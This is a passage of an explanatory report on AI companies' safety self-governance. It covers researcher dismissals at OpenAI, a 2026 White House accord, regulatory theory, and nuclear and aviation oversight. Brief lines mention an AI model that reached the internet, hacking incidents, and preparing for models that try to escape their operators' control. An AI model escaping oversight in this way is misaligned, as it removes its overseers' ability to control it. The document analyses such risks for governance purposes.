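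On 9 October, eight days after the pause ended, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI called it a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

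The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

It is hard to know who is right without the investigation's findings. Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher might break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something it needed to know. If so, the important question would be whether the rule was reasonable.

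The case matters for self-governance because outside evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look. Staff who think they could lose their jobs for speaking frankly will say less, and an evaluation may then miss the worst problems. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI's framework 25% for encouraging staff to speak up, because it mentioned a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate. Anthropic's framework, which promised to protect people who report breaches, scored 90%.

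### The White House accord

The dismissals came ten days after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord on 29 September 2026 promising the White House more outside scrutiny. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though both had signed the 2023 commitments.

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino describes:

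1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. This includes making sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

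Banks use a similar arrangement. Traders have to follow limits on risk, a separate department checks their trades, auditors check that department, and the board hears from all of them. This is meant to force any mistake or lie to get past several people who don't benefit from the trader's bonus.

Rugaber and colleagues point out that companies were already doing some of what the accord covers, or had promised to. How much the accord adds depends on the company. The scores below, from Stelling and colleagues, show how far five of the signers' earlier frameworks provided for the last three layers.

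| Company | Internal audit | External audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |

On paper, the accord requires more of Meta, whose chief executive drafted it, than of Anthropic. But the accord's auditor is supposed to judge whether the controls work, which would be new even for Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier policy had outsiders check only whether the company followed its own procedures.

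The accord has no penalties. The Super Intelligence Force, the task force that oversees it, has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In October it told the laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Without a law behind it, the task force would have to rely on publicity or on powers its members hold in their other jobs. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence.

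In December the six companies agreed to the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

The auditors are due to start a month before any standards have to exist for them to check. Stan adds that they have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, meet every deadline, and still have no finished audit a year later.

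### Is the accord better designed than the 2023 commitments?

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | Seven at first, 16 by July 2024 | Six |
| Subject | Eight promises, from testing and security to watermarks and research on social risks | Control of frontier models |
| Outside checks | Outsiders test models, but nobody checks whether companies keep the promises | An external auditor assesses each company's controls |
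| Reports | Public reports on what models can do and their limits | Reports to a committee of the board |
| Timing | Immediately | Deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 |
| Penalties | None | None |
| Expected law | The promises last until regulation covers the same issues | The steps may later become law |

Wang and colleagues concluded from the 2023 commitments that promises should be precise, suit the companies that make them, and let the public check whether they are kept. The accord suits its companies better than the 2023 commitments did, because it concentrates on those that train and deploy frontier models. The December deadlines also make it easier to see whether a company has done the first few things it promised.

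The text is still vague about the most important parts. It requires "robust internal controls" without saying what would count as robust, and a company chooses its own auditor. Compliance may also be harder for the public to check than it was under the 2023 commitments, because the auditor reports to the company's board and a damning audit could go unpublished.

However, an outside auditor with real access could learn things that Wang and colleagues could not learn from public documents, such as whether a company protects its model weights. If the companies published even a summary of each audit, the accord would be a clear improvement on the 2023 commitments.

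### Why did the promises weaken?

Competition is the reason companies give most openly. Anthropic cited it in February 2026, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their competitors' behaviour a factor in their frameworks. But competition was already intense in 2023, when OpenAI wrote its first framework, so it can't be the whole explanation unless it has intensified or the promises have become harder to keep.

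The promises have probably become more expensive. Suppose pausing would cost a company $4 billion, and promising to pause if necessary earns it public trust worth $200 million. When dangerous models are years away and the chance of having to pause is only 1%, the promise has an expected cost of $40 million and is worth making. Once the chance reaches 30%, the expected cost is $1.2 billion, and a selfish company will drop the promise even if its rivals, its lobbying and the law have not changed.

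Companies that blame competition have to some extent asked for an agreement that binds everyone. But the Future of Life Institute notes that, as of July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had offered to pause only if other well-resourced developers, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None of the three has specified what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Nobody can take up the offers as they stand, and it is hard to tell whether anyone is meant to.

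A weak threat of regulation could also explain the retreat, and a federal law did seem unlikely. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Trump still opposed federal legislation in September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson called agreement on it "elusive", and the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But the threat was growing outside Washington, as California, New York and the European Union were introducing binding rules in the same period. Some of the new laws may even have encouraged vague promises, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less in it.

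The accord also fits the idea that companies respond to political pressure. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken that month, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies made new promises less than two weeks later. But the idea is hard to test here, because the hacking incidents had happened shortly before and could have caused both the worry and the promises.

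The companies that lobby hardest against laws do not seem to be the first to abandon their own rules. Anthropic has supported more regulation than its rivals but dropped its promise to pause. Meta has resisted regulation the most, yet its grade rose. Lobbying could still have a less direct effect, if some companies' lobbying makes a law less likely and all of them then relax their rules. Comparing companies could not detect that effect, and there are too few companies for a convincing comparison anyway.

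New evidence seems mostly to have led companies to tighten their rules. When OpenAI learned in September that a model had reached the internet, it stopped training and tightened its rules. Anthropic cited evidence that a danger threshold is hard to measure, which is a good reason to replace the threshold with a better one but a weaker reason to give up the promise to stop. Companies that loosened their rules without explaining why, as xAI did, can't expect outsiders to assume that new evidence justified the change.

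That leaves competition and the weak threat of a law, and these are especially hard to separate because a law binding every major developer would change both at once. If Congress passed one and the companies then restored their promises to pause, they might have done so because rivals could no longer overtake them or because they feared what Congress might do next. We would learn more from a law that covered only some developers. If a covered developer kept its promise while exempt rivals raced ahead, it would show that it could resist competition, whereas dropping the promise would confirm what Anthropic said in February.

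## Can regulation make self-governance stronger?

Regulation can strengthen self-governance, most reliably when inspectors visit often and keep serious penalties in reserve. It can also weaken self-governance by leading companies to do only what the law demands or to hide what they find. Most of the evidence comes from factories, food processors and nursing homes, so applying it to AI takes some judgement.

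The argument for combining regulation with self-governance is that companies know more than governments about their own risks but have less reason to act on them. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) gives an example from an American drug company's plant in Australia. Headquarters sent about three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit.

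Company inspectors can also use methods that officials can't. One quality manager slipped understrength samples into his laboratory's work to see whether the staff would report them or just write down 100%. Employees tell company inspectors more, too. A drug executive told Braithwaite that his company instructed its staff to volunteer nothing to government inspectors, but its own inspectors could "ask anyone anything and expect an answer".

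Company inspectors can find problems, but they need managers to fix them. In Braithwaite's view, voluntary programmes stop many violations that cost the company money and some that cost it nothing, but managers commonly ignore recommendations that would be expensive in the long run. A law could put pressure on those managers while still using what the company's inspectors know.

### Responsive regulation

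Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, proposed that regulators should treat a company according to how it behaves. They picture the regulator's options as a pyramid, which in its best-known form has six levels:

1. Persuasion: an inspector points out a problem and discusses how to fix it.
2. A warning letter.
3. A civil penalty, such as a fine.
4. Criminal prosecution.
5. Suspension of the company's licence.
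6. Permanent withdrawal of the licence.

The regulator starts with persuasion, takes tougher measures if the company refuses to cooperate, and eases them once the company reforms. The pyramid is wide at the bottom because persuasion should resolve most cases. A second pyramid applies the same idea to whole industries. The government first lets an industry regulate itself, and imposes more detailed rules and stricter enforcement if that fails.

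This way of responding is called tit-for-tat. Ayres and Braithwaite took the economic case for it from John Scholz, who modelled regulation as a repeated game in which the company and the regulator each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better over time if they cooperate, but each can gain in the short term by exploiting the other. A regulator who punishes cheating quickly and then forgives it makes cooperation the company's most profitable choice.

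Persuasion depends on the penalties at the top, as an invented example shows. Suppose complying costs a company 10 a year. Cheating cuts this to 2 for one year, but if an inspector finds out, fines and extra checks raise the next year's cost from 10 to 30. Cheating saves 8 and risks an extra 20, so it pays if the chance of detection is below 40%. If the regulator could raise the cost of the year after detection to 90, cheating would pay only if the chance of detection were below 10%. The regulator could then inspect less often without tempting the company to cheat. As Ayres and Braithwaite put it, agencies can "speak more softly when they are perceived as carrying big sticks".

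Companies also have to believe that the regulator would penalize them. A regulator that can only close a company down will hardly ever do so over a late report, and the company knows this. Penalties of intermediate severity make the threat believable. Federal AI policy in 2026 had very little between the White House accord, which has no penalties, and the export controls on two of Anthropic's models.

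Ayres and Braithwaite also argue for persuasion because many managers want to behave responsibly. Braithwaite and his colleagues watched nursing home inspections and interviewed the people involved. Even where the authorities never prosecuted, managers of for-profit homes often agreed to expensive improvements, explaining that the law required them or that the inspector was right about what the residents needed. Managers like these resented inspectors who assumed the worst of them. Punishing them before trying persuasion can destroy goodwill that the regulator could have used, and companies may respond by looking for loopholes together.

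People probably behave better while an inspector and a researcher are watching, so these observations may overstate how responsible the managers were. Ayres and Braithwaite partly accept this. They write that both managers and inspectors put their "best self forward" when they meet, and they think a good inspector encourages this.

Punishing companies that break the rules can also keep the others cooperating. Chester Bowles, who worked at the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War, concluded that 20% of companies would obey any rule unconditionally and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey, but only if they thought the government would punish the dishonest 5%. These figures are one official's impression, but they fit what AI developers say about careless rivals.

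Under tit-for-tat, the regulator responds only after a company has cheated, so a cheater gets away with it once. This matters more for AI than for nursing homes. One offence is tolerable if it is a badly kept record, but not if it is the release of a model that helps someone start an epidemic. An AI regulator would need to learn about smaller, earlier failures, such as a skipped test or a late incident report, in time to respond before a serious one.

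Ayres and Braithwaite identify two other cases in which persuasion fails. A purely profit-seeking company that will meet the regulator only once has no reason to cooperate, though this is unlikely to describe a developer that releases several models a year. A few organisations resist even when it ruins them. Some inspectors recalled nursing home owners who lost their businesses rather than accept instructions. Fines don't work on such people, so the regulator needs the power to stop them operating.

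### Companies write the rules, and the government enforces them

Under the scheme that Braithwaite called enforced self-regulation, the government would make each company write its own rules. It would work as follows:

1. The company writes rules that suit its own products and risks.
2. A government agency approves them or sends them back as too weak. Citizens' groups can comment, and the rules must meet minimum standards set by the legislature.
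3. The company sets up an independent group of inspectors to enforce the rules.
4. Government inspectors check that this group is independent and tough enough, including how many offenders the company has disciplined.
5. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency. A director who fails to do so commits a crime.
6. Breaking the company's approved rules is an offence under the law.

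The duty to report being overruled would address a common weakness in AI companies' safety frameworks. OpenAI's leaders, for example, can make decisions without its Safety Advisory Group. Under Braithwaite's scheme, they could still overrule the group, but its head would have to tell the government. Under the White House accord, people report to a committee of the company's board instead. Braithwaite considered that option in 1982 and judged it weaker than reporting to the regulator.

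The scheme also lets an agency demand more from companies that can do more. Braithwaite draws on the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, who showed that a stricter uniform standard can make overall results worse. Suppose ten factories each emit 10 tonnes of a pollutant, and breaking an emissions limit carries an expected fine of 80. With a limit of 6 tonnes per factory, compliance costs each factory 50, so they all comply and emit 60 tonnes in total. With a limit of 4 tonnes, compliance costs the five newer factories 70 and the five older ones 100. The older ones risk the fine instead, and total emissions rise to 70 tonnes. An agency that approved separate rules could hold the newer factories to 4 tonnes and the older ones to 6, for a total of 50 tonnes.

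However, separate rules give companies more opportunity to ask for special treatment. A developer could tell officials that its models or customers are unusual, and the officials would often have to rely on the developer's account to judge whether that was true.

### When does it make sense to require a plan?

Enforced self-regulation is one form of management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, contrast this broader category with two more familiar kinds of rule. To prevent explosions at a chemical plant, a government could order the company to install a particular valve or set a maximum number of accidents. Under management-based regulation, it would order the company to work out how an explosion could happen and write a plan to prevent it. Some laws of this kind require the government to approve the plan, and others don't even require the company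 to follow it.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach suits problems where companies differ greatly or change quickly and officials can't easily measure the result they care about. If all chemical plants were alike, the government could find the best valve and require it everywhere. If it could measure safety directly, it could set a target and let companies choose how to meet it. But a plant that has not exploded may be safe or may just have been lucky, so the number of explosions is a poor measure of how well its managers control the danger.

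Frontier AI fits this description well. There are only a few developers, but their methods change so fast that a detailed technical rule could soon be out of date. Officials also cannot wait until there are catastrophes to count. Cibralic, Predd and Girven argue that governments alone are unlikely to manage AI's risks in time because the technology moves faster than regulation. Cibralic and colleagues suggest that frontier developers write safety cases and keep a distinct risk function with a formal way to pass concerns upwards. A management-based law could make any of these practices compulsory.

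How much such a law has to require depends on what companies would do anyway. Coglianese and Lazer separate the cost of making a plan from the cost of carrying it out, which gives four possibilities:

| Would the company profit from making a plan? | Would it then profit from carrying it out? | What the law needs to require |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Making a plan |
| Yes | No | Carrying it out, with enough openness that officials can see what the company learned |
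| No | No | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer expect the last case to be the most common. AI safety work probably falls into it when the work is expensive and customers can't see it, such as preparing for a model that tries to escape its operators' control.

Massachusetts's Toxic Use Reduction Act required companies that used large amounts of toxic chemicals to write a plan to use less, but did not require them to follow it. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects in their plans. Many of these projects presumably saved money in ways the companies hadn't looked for before. The survey doesn't show how large the projects were, or whether companies skipped the ones that would have helped the public most.

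American food safety shows how hard it is to require both steps. In the 1990s regulators began requiring food processors to identify the points at which food could become contaminated and write procedures to control them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could visit fish processors only once a year, and usually checked a single product line. During about half of these visits the line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the programme began, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rules.

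The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every meat and poultry plant it oversaw. They could see whether a plant followed its plan, but many didn't know enough about microbes to judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need another five years to review all the plans.

### Two tests in American industry

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) asked when companies that commit to self-regulation follow through. American environmental regulators encourage such commitments. Under the EPA's Audit Policy, for example, a company that finds, reports and corrects its own violations can receive a lower penalty. Short and Toffel examined whether commitments led to better compliance in a sample of industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

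Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made those commitments without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement that deters violations.

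Close surveillance helped while explicit threats did not, perhaps because a manager who makes a promise freely is more likely to believe in it, and frequent inspections then keep it a priority. A manager who promises under threat may only want the threat to go away. But regulators don't choose whom to threaten at random. If they mostly threaten companies they already distrust, some of those companies would have broken their promises anyway.

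The result is compatible with the big stick that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, because they also want regulators to keep it in the background for as long as possible. A company can know that an agency has the power to close it down even if the agency never sends a letter threatening to. The White House accord relies on auditors the companies choose, so it lacks the government surveillance that was associated with success in this study.

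In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) tested planning laws in fourteen American states, which required manufacturers to review their production and set goals for reducing pollution. Bennear compared changes in toxic releases at plants covered by these laws with changes at plants elsewhere, using data on about 31,000 plants over several years. Comparing changes rather than totals matters because a state with many chemical plants will have high releases regardless of its laws.

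Plants that had to plan cut their releases by about 30% more than the others, and were more likely to change their production to create less pollution in the first place. But the effect lasted only about six years. Perhaps companies found the cheap improvements first, and later planning led to few others they were willing to pay for. If so, an AI law that only required developers to write plans might also do most of its good early on. It would then need to require more, or make companies look for improvements again whenever the technology changed.

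States that passed planning laws may also have differed in other ways, such as having voters who cared more about pollution. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* offers some support through a different approach. It uses variation in when states adopted pollution-prevention programmes, and finds strong evidence that such programmes can affect toxic releases.

Both studies rely on plants' own reports. When regulators get better at monitoring, reported releases may rise or fall, depending on how well regulators can verify the reports. A plant that expects a check may report pollution it used to leave out, so its reported releases can rise while its real ones fall. Similarly, a jump in reported AI incidents after a new law might mean that developers had become more honest rather than more careless.

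### How can a law weaken voluntary effort?

A legal minimum can become the most a company does, especially if its extra safety work was meant to head off the law. Lawyers may also advise against promising more than the law requires if the company could be punished for breaking those promises. Coglianese and Lazer note that companies may come to treat even voluntary guidance as compulsory, and so lose the freedom to find something better.

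Some companies do more than the minimum. Braithwaite describes a drug company that rejected a batch for being slightly too strong, although the FDA would probably never have noticed. The quality control director said the company did it to teach employees to follow specifications without exception. Regulation didn't remove that reason, because the company still wanted reliable staff.

A law can also make companies more guarded about what they look for and write down. Coglianese and Lazer illustrate this with a company that sees a 10% chance that studying its production will reveal a way to save $1 million. The study is worth up to $100,000 to the company. That changes if the government can force the company to make any improvement it discovers, and there is also a 10% chance of finding one that would help the public but cost the company $2 million. The company would then lose an average of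 $100,000 by doing the study, before counting the cost of the study itself, so it has a financial reason not to do it.

An AI developer could face the same choice. If it had to fix every dangerous capability that its tests revealed, it might run fewer tests or choose easier ones. The government could require the tests as well as the repairs, but it would still need to know whether the tests were any good. The hazards that only a company's own experts can find are often the easiest for it to hide. Coglianese and Lazer suggest protecting whistleblowers, punishing false records and having outsiders take some of the measurements. American regulators have also tried to assure companies that they will generally not use internal environmental audits against them. This encourages honest audits but means overlooking some of the violations they reveal.

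Using private supervisors doesn't necessarily solve this. Insurers can monitor their customers and refuse to cover careless ones, but Trout notes that critics have documented insurers encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. An auditor paid by the company has a similar reason to be lenient.

Finally, a penalty can lead people to treat a duty as something they can pay to skip. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini showed this in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, the researchers had six of the centres introduce a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing.

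Late arrivals at the six centres roughly doubled over the next few weeks. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now think of the extra time as a service they were paying for, and it was cheap compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but parents kept arriving late just as often, perhaps because they now thought of the service as free.

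The experiment shows what can happen when a small fine replaces a personal obligation. A company may have less sense of obligation to lose, since many managers already compare the cost of obeying a rule with the expected fine. A developer that would lose $20 million by delaying a release for safety tests might pay a $1 million fine to skip them, whether or not it ever felt obliged to run them. The fine fails with such companies because it is too low, and a higher one would work.

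The experiment is more relevant to the people inside a company. Engineers who run extra tests because they feel responsible for the result may stop if the company leaves the decision to its compliance department and asks only whether the law requires the tests. If this happened, repealing the law might not bring the habit back, just as dropping the fine didn't make the parents punctual again.

Regulators can make a penalty less like a price. The parents paid the same amount however often they were late, whereas a company facing a pyramid of penalties gets a harsher one each time and can eventually lose its licence. Publicity helps too. Braithwaite and Brent Fisse interviewed executives at large companies that had been through scandals, and found that they cared deeply about their reputations even when the scandal had not hurt profits. A regulator who publicly declares that a company broke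 its own safety rules therefore imposes a penalty that the company can't simply budget for.

### When should we expect support, and when displacement?

A law is most likely to strengthen self-governance if officials can tell good safety work from bad and check it repeatedly. It also helps if penalties start low but can become severe, and if the law requires companies to look for dangers as well as deal with them. A law is more likely to displace self-governance if officials see only paperwork, if the fine is small and never rises, or if companies are penalized for the dangers they find but not for failing to look.

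Short and Toffel found that companies with poor records were the least likely to keep their commitments, which complicates the advice to begin with persuasion. A regulator might therefore start higher up the pyramid with a developer that has already broken its promises, and allow more self-governance to one that has kept them. That would also give developers a reason to keep voluntary promises before any law applied to them.

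Because a frontier AI regulator would oversee perhaps a dozen companies, it could keep inspectors at each of them all year, which the FDA can't do with thousands of food processors. But the meat inspectors were at their plants all year too, and many couldn't judge the plans they were enforcing. An AI inspector would have to judge whether a test could have missed a dangerous capability, and the developers employ most of the people who can do that.

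## What do nuclear power and aviation show?

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have also struggled to find inspectors who understand the technology and don't already work for the companies. Both industries dealt with this partly by using company staff. Nuclear engineers inspect one another's plants, and Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's aircraft on the government's behalf. The nuclear arrangement has a good reputation, although its effect is hard to measure. Boeing's arrangement contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

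### How the nuclear industry polices itself

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted stricter government standards, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects and grades every plant.

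Their shared reputation gave the companies a selfish reason to do this. Taylor and Wolak's *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (2012) quotes the head of Detroit Edison, who told other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) draws on more than a hundred interviews to describe how appalling safety practices had been before the accident and how INPO helped change them.

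The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes how INPO worked when 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

INPO inspected each site every two years. An inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the plant. Of the roughly 20 people on a team, a third were permanent inspectors and a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest joined for that inspection only and could not come from the company that owned the plant. The team watched how people worked, and INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to aim at ticking boxes. It paid its approximately 400 employees as much as the industry would have, which government agencies usually can't do. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor.

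Each plant received a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. Any executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO recognized only the plants with a 1, which were about 40% of all plants. A former nuclear executive compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

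The grades also affected what companies paid for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which belongs jointly to the plant owners, charged lower premiums to plants with better grades. A company that left INPO would have had to show NEIL that it had found equally good oversight elsewhere, and none had ever tried. These insurance terms made it hard for a company to free-ride on the others' safety work.

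INPO did not tell the public the grades. Secrecy probably made plant staff more candid, but it also prevented people living near a badly run plant from learning that it was badly run. Companies that depend on a shared reputation also have a reason to hide one another's failings. Trout describes a lawsuit in which the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer. When damaging evidence about both companies began to come out, other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly.

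INPO leaves lobbying to a separate body, the Nuclear Energy Institute. The heads of both described their different roles at a 2026 conference, according to a transcript from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026). Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists its focus on safety "and nothing else" among five reasons why it works. Many of the same companies pay for both bodies, so the separation doesn't make INPO independent of the industry. But it does mean that INPO's inspectors don't have to criticise a plant and then defend it in Congress.

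The NRC licenses nuclear plants, does its own inspections and can shut a plant down. Taylor and Wolak put its budget at $1 billion and its staff at 4,000, about ten times INPO's, although the NRC also regulates radioactive materials and waste. INPO met the NRC four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants. The arrangement resembles responsive regulation, with INPO doing most of the persuading and the NRC able to impose the severe penalties.

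### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known case shows how much it needed the NRC. In December 1984, its inspectors found clear signs of decline at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, and told the company's two top executives. A year later, INPO gave the plant a grade of 5, and INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". After more visits and private meetings, INPO raised the grade to 4 in late 1986. Pate recounted this in a letter that the company's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

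According to the oil spill commission, a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown. But Peach Bottom kept running for about 15 months after it first received that grade.

In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the shifts and make the operators more professional. The engineers told managers about the operators' behaviour, and when nothing improved they told the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

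Documents from the time suggest that the engineers prompted this order, although the oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) attributes the order to information the NRC received that month about operators sleeping or leaving the control room unattended. Pate also wrote that the engineers had blown the whistle. INPO had been warning the company for more than two years by then, and the NRC closed the plant within weeks of the tip.

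INPO had more success after the shutdown. The company's recovery plan mostly blamed the operators, and Pate told a committee of its board that any improvements were unlikely to last. In December 1987 he insisted on seeing the company's internal investigation, which the chief operating officer had refused to share. In interviews, witnesses had described video games, rubber-band fights and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

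In January 1988 Pate wrote to the board committee that the operators' conduct was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC. Austin forwarded it on 29 January and resigned five days later, according to testimony by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). The NRC ordered the company to pay $1.25 million, the agency's largest fine up to then, and proposed fines for 33 operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989.

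INPO recognised the problem early and understood its cause better than the company did. But it could not make the executives act while the plant was running and earning money. They became much easier to persuade once they needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant.

### How much of the improvement is due to INPO?

American nuclear power has improved a great deal since 1979. It has had no other accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, and the oil spill commission reports far fewer emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. Taylor and Wolak found that plants produced less than 50% of their maximum output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. However, output mainly measures reliability, and a company could raise it for a while by putting off repairs.

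Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined INPO, so there are no American plants outside it for comparison. In the same years, the NRC tightened its rules and operators gained experience. Taylor and Wolak consider INPO a major factor, but point out that the government regulated the plants' revenues, so owners had little to gain from taking risks. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, said the companies' own teams "deserve the bulk of the credit".

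INPO also took time to become effective. Some members challenged it in its first five years, according to slides from a 2011 talk at CSIS, and the industry responded by giving it more authority. Even then, neither INPO nor the NRC caught the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Workers there found in 2002 that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure.

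The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, has faulted both bodies for inspecting some plants too gently. In *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, it complains that when guards were later caught sleeping at Peach Bottom, the NRC did not even fine the owner.

The NRC may also be losing some of its independence. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) links this to a May 2025 White House order and to AI companies' urgent demand for electricity, which has put pressure on nuclear regulators to reconsider their safety standards. If the NRC becomes reluctant to close a plant, executives who ignore INPO will have less to fear.

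### Sharing information in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew descended too early, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn TWA's.

The government then set up a confidential system for reporting such near misses. Pilots and air traffic controllers send reports to the space agency NASA, which removes the names before sharing what it learns. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can take away their licences. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days.

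The Commercial Aviation Safety Team applies a similar idea to whole companies. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA examine accident and flight data together, choose the most dangerous problems and agree on fixes. The team was part of the response to two national commissions that asked in 1997 for an 80% cut in the accident rate within ten years. GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, described that goal as challenging. Its report *Aviation Safety* (2000) found that the problems chosen for commercial flights had accounted for over three-quarters of fatal accidents between 1988 and 1997.

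According to FAA material published by the road safety agency NHTSA (2016), the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's approach cut the fatality risk in American commercial aviation by 83% over ten years. To calculate this risk, the team counts each accident as the share of people on board who died. A crash that kills 50 of 100 people counts as half a "planeload", and one that kills everyone counts as a full one, whatever the size of the aircraft. The team then adds these up and divides by the number of flights to get the chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight. Its *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) lists 65 accidents, which add up to 13.9 planeloads.

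The team can't take all the credit for the 83% decline. Flying was already becoming safer around the world. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that the risk to passengers has halved about every ten years for five decades. *Flying's never been safer, says MIT study* (2024) puts the risk at one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The American decline was much faster than a halving, but it started from some bad years. Two crashes in 1996 alone killed 340 people, and the risk would probably have fallen afterwards anyway. The FAA has also credited new aircraft and new regulations.

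Collecting information doesn't help unless somebody acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found records of more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there. The FAA had access to the data but had not closed the helicopter route.

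### How Boeing employees approved the 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. They have to apply the FAA's rules, but the manufacturer pays them and decides their promotions. An INPO inspector on loan from another company doesn't have this conflict of interest, because INPO doesn't let people inspect their own employer.

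Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. Bad sensor readings set it off repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crews could not regain control, and everyone on board both flights died.

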